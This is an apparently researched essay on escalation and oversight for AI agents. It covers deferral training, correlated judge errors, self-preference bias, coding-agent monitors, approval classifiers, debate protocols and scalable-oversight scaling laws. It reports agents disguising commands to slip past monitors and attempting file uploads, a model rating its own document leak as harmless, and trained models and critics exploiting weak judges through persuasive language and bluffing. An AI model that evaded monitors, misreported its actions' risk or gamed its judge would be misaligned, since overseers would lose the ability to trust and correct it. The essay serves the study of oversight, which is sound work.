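A system can also use records of when the reviewer was right to learn when to escalate. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) added a "defer" output to a classifier and trained it on examples that included both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training always rewarded the correct answer, and it also rewarded deferring when the expert was right. Ideally, the system learns to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as it is. A designer can also penalize deferring to account for the expert's time.

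This method also lets the classifier specialise. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert judges the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one.

The pair becomes more accurate, but the classifier becomes less useful as a check on the expert. The classifier may be weakest on the cases it defers, so it could do little if the expert were unavailable or began to make mistakes. In an escalation path, this kind of training would therefore make the system depend more on the final arbiter.

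Most of these methods also assume that the expert's reliability stays constant, but Mou and Wynn (2026) note in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that people get tired. Training can also go wrong when there are several experts to choose from. In one test in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), with five models as the experts, an existing method deferred every case, which defeats the purpose of a lower layer.

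### When the confidence is wrong

Both approaches depend on estimates of who is likely to be right. Suppose the first reviewer in the $5 and $20 example overstates its confidence by 15 points. It then stops escalating once its true accuracy reaches 60%, instead of 75%. On a case where its true accuracy is 62%, it accepts an expected loss of $7.60 to avoid a $5 review. An underconfident reviewer escalates cases where the review costs more than the expected loss.

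Learning to defer compares a model's estimated chance of being right with an expert's, and an error in either estimate can misdirect a case. If the model has a 70% chance of being right but its score implies 85%, it keeps a case that should go to an expert who has an 80% chance. If both estimates are too high by the same amount, the case still goes to the right place.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on predicting recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or whether a lender approved a loan. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%, while their implied estimates ranged from 76% to 97%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average (80% estimated, 78% actual), but only because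 large errors cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one about toxic comments.

The models also had different accuracy thresholds for acting. GPT-5-mini escalated about half of its cases when its accuracy was 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Swapping one for the other could greatly change the escalation rate, even under the same written rule.

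GPT-5-mini's share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87% when the researchers told it that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason for longer. Fine-tuning brought a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to 100%, but its prompts stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Without that information, its score fell to about 84%. The model had learned to apply Chow's rule to a known accuracy, which is easier than estimating its own.

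A designer can also use several thresholds instead of one. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case.

### Disagreement between reviewers

A confidence trigger misses cases in which the first reviewer is certain and wrong. A second model can expose some of them by giving a different answer, and *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes sending such cases to a stronger model. But if both models make the same mistake, they agree, and the case never reaches the stronger model.

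Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of harmful actions, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

In the earlier example, with *m* at 10% and independent errors, both reviewers miss 1% of harmful actions and disagree on 18%. If ρ is 0.56, both miss 6% and disagree on 8%. The second reviewer then catches 40% of the first one's misses, down from 90%.

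A correlation of 0.56 between judges' errors is realistic for today's strong models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, which would make the judges look more alike than they are. In the paper's tests, random label noise hardly changed the correlation among weaker models, but a few bad labels matter more for judges that are wrong on only about 8% of pairs.

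Earlier studies also found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors were independent. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even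 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An AI reviewer may therefore be too lenient towards mistakes it would make itself.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures. In the first set, the models gave different wrong answers in the other 40% of joint errors, which would at least have raised a dispute. When reviewers can only allow or block an action, two who are both wrong must agree,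 so no dispute arises.

Adding reviewers exposes more errors but also creates more disputes. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models marked roughly 1,000 short answers and disagreed on 155. Their combined score was wrong on 156 answers. All three models made the same error on 89 of these, so more than half of the errors raised no dispute.

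In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. Escalating every disagreement would have sent the other 681 items to the arbiter, including about 250 of the 280 that the models' majority vote got wrong. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a panel would probably raise fewer disputes on clearer cases.

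These results favour sending disagreements up rather than settling them by a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so most of the questions the majority got wrong had a correct answer among the models' responses, though an arbiter would still have had to recognise it.

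Another option is to choose reviewers that differ more. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of smaller, openly available models, but the smaller models were right on only about 66% of pairs. On these figures, replacing one of two frontier judges with a smaller model would reduce the errors they share by a quarter, from about 4.8% of pairs to about 3.6%. It would also send the arbiter about five times as many disputes, because the two reviewers would disagree on about 35% of pairs instead of 6.5%.

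A remedy that needs fewer resources is to use confidence when disagreement fails to flag a case. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examines a triage system whose models unanimously rated 25,642 cases as normal, although 448 were dangerous. The paper ranks such cases by a score that depends mainly on one model's confidence. With capacity to review 15% of all cases, this ranking sent 411 of the 448 to a reviewer. It helps little when the models are all confidently wrong.

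### Severity and OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

Under Chow's rule, the worse an error would be, the more confident a reviewer must be to decide a case without escalating it. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as having to do another review, the threshold is 75% confidence, but if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9%. It can therefore make sense to escalate a very dangerous case even when the first reviewer is almost certain of its answer. But the reviewer has to recognise the danger first, and it does not escalate a case that it wrongly rates as minor.

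OpenAI uses severity to decide which sessions of its internal coding agents people should review. In March 2026 it described a monitor, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read whole sessions after the fact, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and OpenAI sent higher-severity cases to people for review within 30 minutes. The monitor caught agents disguising commands to get them past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet.

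The trade outlet IT Brief Australia reported that, in the first five months, about 1,000 of tens of millions of sessions raised moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from OpenAI's deliberate tests of the system. No real session reached the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. The moderate-severity alerts averaged fewer than seven a day, so the workload looks manageable, but a low escalation rate is good news only if the monitor misses little.

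OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every incident that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. A monitor that failed this test would clearly be inadequate, but passing it doesn't establish a miss rate, because employees report only what they notice, which is probably also easy for a monitor to detect. Suppose 100 sessions contain serious misbehaviour, obvious in 30 and subtle in 70. If the monitor catches all the obvious cases and 14 of the subtle ones, and employees report ten of the obvious ones, the monitor has flagged every reported incident but missed 56 of the 100.

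Even if the reported incidents were typical, 20 without a miss would be too few to rule out a true miss rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

A random audit of unflagged sessions would avoid the selection problem, but it works poorly when misbehaviour is rare. If one unflagged session in 100,000 were harmful, an audit of 10,000 would probably find none. Planting known attacks is more practical, although it measures misses only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

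OpenAI's coverage figure leaves a smaller gap, though 0.1% of tens of millions could still be tens of thousands of sessions. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from custom or local setups. The monitor might also share blind spots with the agents it watches, since both are OpenAI models. OpenAI runs several monitors on each session, including older models, which should help if their errors differ as much as those of the strong and weak judges that Hossain and colleagues tested.

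### Tiered Agentic Oversight

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a medical system, TAO, that combines several triggers for escalation. Its language-model agents work in three tiers, in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent reports a level of risk from low to critical, a confidence score, its reasoning, and whether it recommends escalation. Either one agent's recommendation or a joint decision by the tier is enough to start an escalation. The next tier can accept the case or return it with feedback. A separate agent then reads all the opinions and makes the final assessment, unless the case goes to a clinician.

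TAO chooses its agents before the assessment begins and cannot add any later. A case cannot go to the next tier if TAO has not recruited an agent for that tier, even if the lower agents recommend escalation.

The researchers compared TAO with ten other methods on five healthcare safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, TAO scored 62.0% on medical triage, against 57.1% for the best alternative. On a set of adversarial medical prompts, it scored 64.6%, against 60.6% for the best alternative. Its leads on the other three benchmarks were small enough to be chance variation between runs.

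When they also removed agents from one tier at a time, safety fell most without the three first-tier agents and least without the only third-tier agent. Part of that difference could come from removing three agents instead of one. A comparison of model strength gives better evidence that the first tier matters. Putting the strongest models in the first tier and the weakest in the last was nearly as safe as using the strongest everywhere, while the reverse order was noticeably less safe.

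This result counts against the usual design of a cheap first layer with a strong reviewer above it. But putting the strongest model first would be expensive in a system like OpenAI's, where the first layer has to check everything.

In another test, the researchers added agents told to understate risks and resist escalation. TAO's safety score fell as the number of these agents grew, but it stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems. One reason may be that any single honest agent can still start an escalation. In a separate study with clinicians, expert feedback raised TAO's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%.

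TAO's agents often requested human review while reporting high confidence. In most requests made with confidence above 0.90, the agent had rated the case as high or critical risk. The score measures confidence in the risk assessment, so these agents were nearly certain that the case was dangerous. If low confidence were the only trigger for review, those cases would not have reached a clinician.

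## When a model has the last word, and what debate adds

In Codex and Claude Code, a model rules on most of the actions sent for approval. It can rule while the agent waits, examine every action that a trigger escalates, and apply the same instructions to the thousandth request of the day as to the first. It can also do tedious work that people tend to skip. For example, Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to work out any command that an agent's script assembles from pieces and judge the result. People accepted 93% of Claude Code's manual permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so that rate doesn't prove people were careless, but someone who clicks "approve" that often can easily stop reading.

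A model doesn't tire, but it does make some mistakes consistently.

### Going easy on its own work

Many systems ask a model to check what it has just done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared asking in the conversation that produced the action with asking in a new conversation where the user supplies the action. On patches for real software bugs, models rating in a new conversation scored a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when a model rated a patch from its previous turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response.

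In another test, the bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch written under the influence of planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them. Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably help.

Telling a model that it had written the patch changed little. The bias was strongest when a model rated output it really had just generated, and weak or absent for actions by people or other models. A developer who tests a monitor on stored actions from other models could therefore miss the bias. An easy remedy is to make the ruling in a separate conversation, as Auto-review and auto mode both do.

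A judge working in a separate conversation still prefers answers like its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own medical answers with how outside judges rank the same answers. Every model tested ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the preference persists when judges grade against a fixed list of criteria, and that it is stronger for outputs a judge recognises as its own.

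Some of this may not be favouritism. A model that gets a hard question wrong will probably also approve its own wrong answer, because it makes the same mistake when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore argues for comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for those of an equally capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference. In an escalation path, the harmful action gets through in either case, but the cause affects the remedy. Disguising who wrote something can only help with favouritism, while using a different model with different weaknesses could help with both favouritism and repeated mistakes.

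### Explanations that sound right

Judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, changed its verdict on 32% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models. Adding harmless padding to an answer still swayed the stronger models, but much less. Asking the same model several times and taking a vote is a poor fix, because the repeated verdicts had error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97.

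An arbiter that approves actions usually judges one action rather than a pair, so the order of answers matters less than the explanation given with the action. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of explanations. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right, changing the explanation while keeping the answer the same.

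| Explanation attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification did as much damage as an argument written to persuade. The judges became more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, but not noticeably worse at telling the two apart. As a result, their miss rate rose from about 58% to about 70% while their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so anyone who checked only accuracy would hardly notice the change. An unrelated explanation made all 14 judges reject more answers, which suggests that the judges are swayed by support for the particular answer.

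Cai and colleagues tried warning the judge and having it solve the question first, but the protection was limited and varied between models. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one, although explanations did sway Luna on a separate set of questions. Newer arbiters may therefore be harder to sway, but it would be unwise to assume so.

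Auto mode's mistakes about consent look similar. The classifier has, for example, taken the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one, although its instructions are strict about consent. Under those instructions, "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order, and anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

### What auto mode's classifier is shown

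Anthropic guards against persuasion by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. This is usually enough to judge an action. If a web page contains instructions to upload a file of passwords, the classifier never receives the page, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for it.

Anthropic also tested two alternatives. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on the set of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame its own conduct. Showing only the actions, without the user's messages, gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested. The overeager set has only 52 actions, so small differences on it mean little. Cai and colleagues' results are consistent with Anthropic's,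 though they come from questions about images.

Withholding tool results from the classifier makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have found it in a list of the user's own jobs, or it may have guessed. The classifier can't tell, because the list was a tool result. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. Under the rule against details that the agent chose for itself, the missing information should mostly cause false alarms, which Anthropic accepts because withholding tool results gives better protection against planted instructions.

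Delegation creates another gap. When the main agent hands work to a second agent, its instruction appears where a user's message normally goes, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wanted. It also checks the second agent's full record of actions when the work comes back, but a flag at that point only adds a warning.

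Codex's Auto-review makes nearly the opposite choice and gives its reviewer the main agent's visible updates and the relevant tool results. The two companies measured their systems on different actions, so we can't tell from their error rates which choice is better. As a compromise, the surrounding software, rather than the agent, could attach a note identifying the tool result that "abc123" came from, so that the arbiter would have this fact without the agent's argument for the action.

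### Debate

Hiding an agent's arguments from the arbiter also hides the good ones. This is tolerable when the arbiter can judge an action by looking at it, but not when the work is too long or difficult to assess unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes keeping the arguments and adding an opponent. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. One model's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

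If that holds, the judge doesn't need to understand the whole problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model writes a large code change, and its opponent objects that a particular function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The first model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check the version number in a minute without reading the change.

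Counting prime numbers illustrates the narrowing. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to 26. At least one count must then be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he chose until the range is down to a single number.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two parts | Part Bob challenges |
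| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 and 11 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 and 5 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 91 |

The judge checks some addition and one number. Since 91 is 7 × 13, Alice loses. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the first trillion numbers would take only about 40 rounds.

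Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks a single answer can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect debaters, the same judge can handle everything in PSPACE, which is thought to be far larger and includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves. In a small experiment, two agents competed by revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that received only six, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

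But the outcome depends entirely on the last judgement. The number 91 looks prime but isn't. If the judge believes it is, Alice wins and the judge endorses a false total, even though Bob made no mistake. This judge would be right about 99 of the 100 numbers, yet Alice could win every time, because she chooses where to hide the extra prime. A judge's average accuracy on simple claims is therefore the wrong figure to rely on, since a capable debater will look for the claims the judge gets wrong.

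Irving and colleagues also proposed debate as a way to train models. Once training has made the models honest, they can answer without debating. Because human time is scarce, they suggested training another model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. So even with debate, a model would often make the final decision. An escalation path could instead run a debate on each live case that is escalated. This takes more work per case but gives the arbiter an opposing view when it needs one.

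### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could refute Alice because he knew which half of each range was wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated physics problems, the honest side often lacked that knowledge. A dishonest debater could build what the paper calls an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

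Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the claim into two statements, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X other than itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't say which, since knowing would be a big step towards factoring the number. Repeatedly splitting the claim and picking a half at random will almost certainly end at a true claim.

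A judge might learn to distrust that trick, but honest arguments can look the same, which is a more serious difficulty. An honest expert may also need a long argument in which every step has to hold, and a dishonest opponent can say there must be a mistake somewhere without pointing to it. A judge who sides with the critic will reject sound but complicated arguments, while one who sides with the author will accept obfuscated ones. Spot checks hardly help. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 20 at random finds it 2% of the time.

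Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They had no solution, and concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer this by changing what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the flaw. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has the direction right, and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's next estimate.

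Suppose Alice offers five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each an 80% chance of being true. He also states that exactly one is false, so he can reject the main claim without locating the error. To gain, Alice has to find a subclaim on which 80% is badly wrong. Not knowing where the flaw is now hurts her, because she will probably choose a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only 20 points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 4 points.

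An honest Alice can still win against a Bob who assigns unreasonably low probabilities, because she knows which subclaims are true. She keeps choosing the subclaim where his probability is furthest off. Eventually, either he has to contradict himself or the human judge contradicts him. The points at stake grow each round, so catching him late makes up for her earlier losses.

This guarantee for an honest prover needs two assumptions. One is that the prover can actually answer every subclaim in her argument. The other is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if giving each subclaim a chance of at most ε of being wrong makes the conclusion wrong with a probability of at most

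ρ × ε

Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Changing the conclusion would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. An argument with 1,000 steps that all have to hold has a ρ of 1,000. Scientific evidence is often robust like the drug example, but mathematical proofs usually aren't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might leave mathematical subclaims to proof-checking software.

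When an argument isn't stable enough, the protocol errs towards rejecting it. An honest prover may therefore lose, though a dishonest one still can't expect to gain. In an escalation path, that would mean more false alarms rather than more misses, which is preferable for dangerous actions.

The main theorem in the 2025 version contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and fixed it, and they are now co-authors of the July 2026 version. Even in the corrected version, the bound on Bob's computing effort grows with 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so the splits have to stay small. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It gives models a reason to become truthful in training, but an arbiter ruling on one deletion needs assurance that the right side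 wins that particular case, which the guarantee doesn't provide. Nor does debate correct a person who is systematically wrong about the last claim.

### How judges do with a debate in front of them

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate helped in early studies, up to 2024, mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, the gains were small or absent. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the judge more information rather than from better checking.

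Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the material. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared debate, in which a critic also gave a view, with consultancy, in which the proposer argued alone. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

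| Debater → judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

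Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tried to verify the critic's objection. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the exchange instead of checking it. This is a promising hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairs, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. Where debate worked, it mostly reduced the oversight system's misses, the cases where a judge endorses a wrong solution.

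The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain and rebuttals added nothing, so a designer could get most of the benefit by asking one independent critic for an objection before the arbiter rules. It would be worth testing first whether the critic outperforms the arbiter and whether the arbiter checks the critic's claims. These problems had verifiable answers, though, and a critic may have less to offer on a much vaguer question, such as whether a user consented to an action.

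*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models as judges. The judges chose between two statements about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single model arguing for one side produced no improvement. Among models without implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

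The title makes the models sound worse than they were. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people, who ended only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. The models had less to learn from the debate, and some of them were as likely to be persuaded to abandon a correct answer as to adopt one.

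Letting several judges discuss a case doesn't reliably help either. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three identical models, requiring a consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave in to the majority, and did so more often when the minority was right. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on right-or-wrong judgements. No group that discussed its answers was more accurate than its strongest member, and the best three-judge vote beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

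Training tests a judge much harder, because a model gets thousands of chances to find out what the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the model argued alone, it learned to win approval with authoritative language and other tricks, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic was trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two.

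The difference of just over two points is small. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. The researchers think debate training will likely lead to exploiting the judge by default unless something restrains the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to bluff, and the judge often believed it. Giving the other side an extra round to reply made up for some of the judge's weakness, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals are useless without training.

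### When the judge is much weaker

In most of these experiments the judge was only somewhat weaker than the models it judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how oversight deteriorates as the gap widens. They had language models play four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight, and gave each model an Elo rating in each role. Elo ratings come from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

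1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D* ÷ 400))

where *D* is the opponent's rating in the game minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives 9%. The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general ability |
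| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading, because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%, while a random player in the other games would almost never win. At this gap, the judge's estimated advantage over a coin is under two percentage points. The trend does favour debate, since better judges did better, while better debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

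These estimates already allow for chains of overseers, which the researchers call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, as it is along an escalation path. Adding steps narrows the capability gap at each one but creates more opportunities to fail.

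To see which effect is larger, suppose the final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. The table applies the Elo formula to two games, one that gives an overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally capable opponent and one that gives no advantage.

| Steps in the chain | Success with a 600-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
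| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.004% |

A chain can make a nearly hopeless task succeed more often than not, but only if overseeing is much easier than evading oversight at equal ability. Otherwise, extra steps make success less likely. Even in the favourable game, the best chain fails more than a third of the time, which would be alarming if failure meant losing control of a powerful system.

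The exact percentages deserve little weight. The games are simple, the models were instructed to deceive, and both sides were models from 2025 or earlier. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but if an early overseer approves a model that is secretly untrustworthy, that model becomes the next overseer, and every later ruling depends on it.

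## When the final arbiter is a person

A person at the top of an escalation path knows some things that a model has to guess. The user who typed "clean up the PR" knows whether they meant to include overwriting the shared history. A person can also be held accountable for a decision in a way that a model can't. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Approval prompts in coding agents are a good place to look for this illusion, because a large experiment has measured how often people refuse dangerous ones.

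### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

When Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, it published an experiment in support of the change. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

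The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could block a command alone, they would stop 943 commands, only six more than the classifier by itself. If both had to agree, as they do when a person can overturn the classifier's blocks, they would stop 137, or 13%. That figure is probably too low, since a person who knows that a classifier has flagged a command should read it more carefully. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught, so some commands seem to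 be hard for both to catch.

Early in a session the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue may explain this decline, but it accounts for only a small part of the misses. Eliminating it would raise the testers' overall catch rate only from about 14% to the 17% seen early in a session. Anthropic also doesn't report how it chose when to make the swap. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, the late group would contain more careless testers, which would explain some of the decline without fatigue.

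### Would real users do better?

The sample is large enough that chance is not a serious worry (the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 16%). But the testers may not have behaved like users, because they had no stake in the code and each faced a single planted danger in an otherwise routine session. With one observation per person, we also can't tell whether a seventh of the testers read every prompt or all of them read a seventh of the prompts. This matters to a designer because choosing better reviewers helps in the first case and changing the prompts helps in the second.

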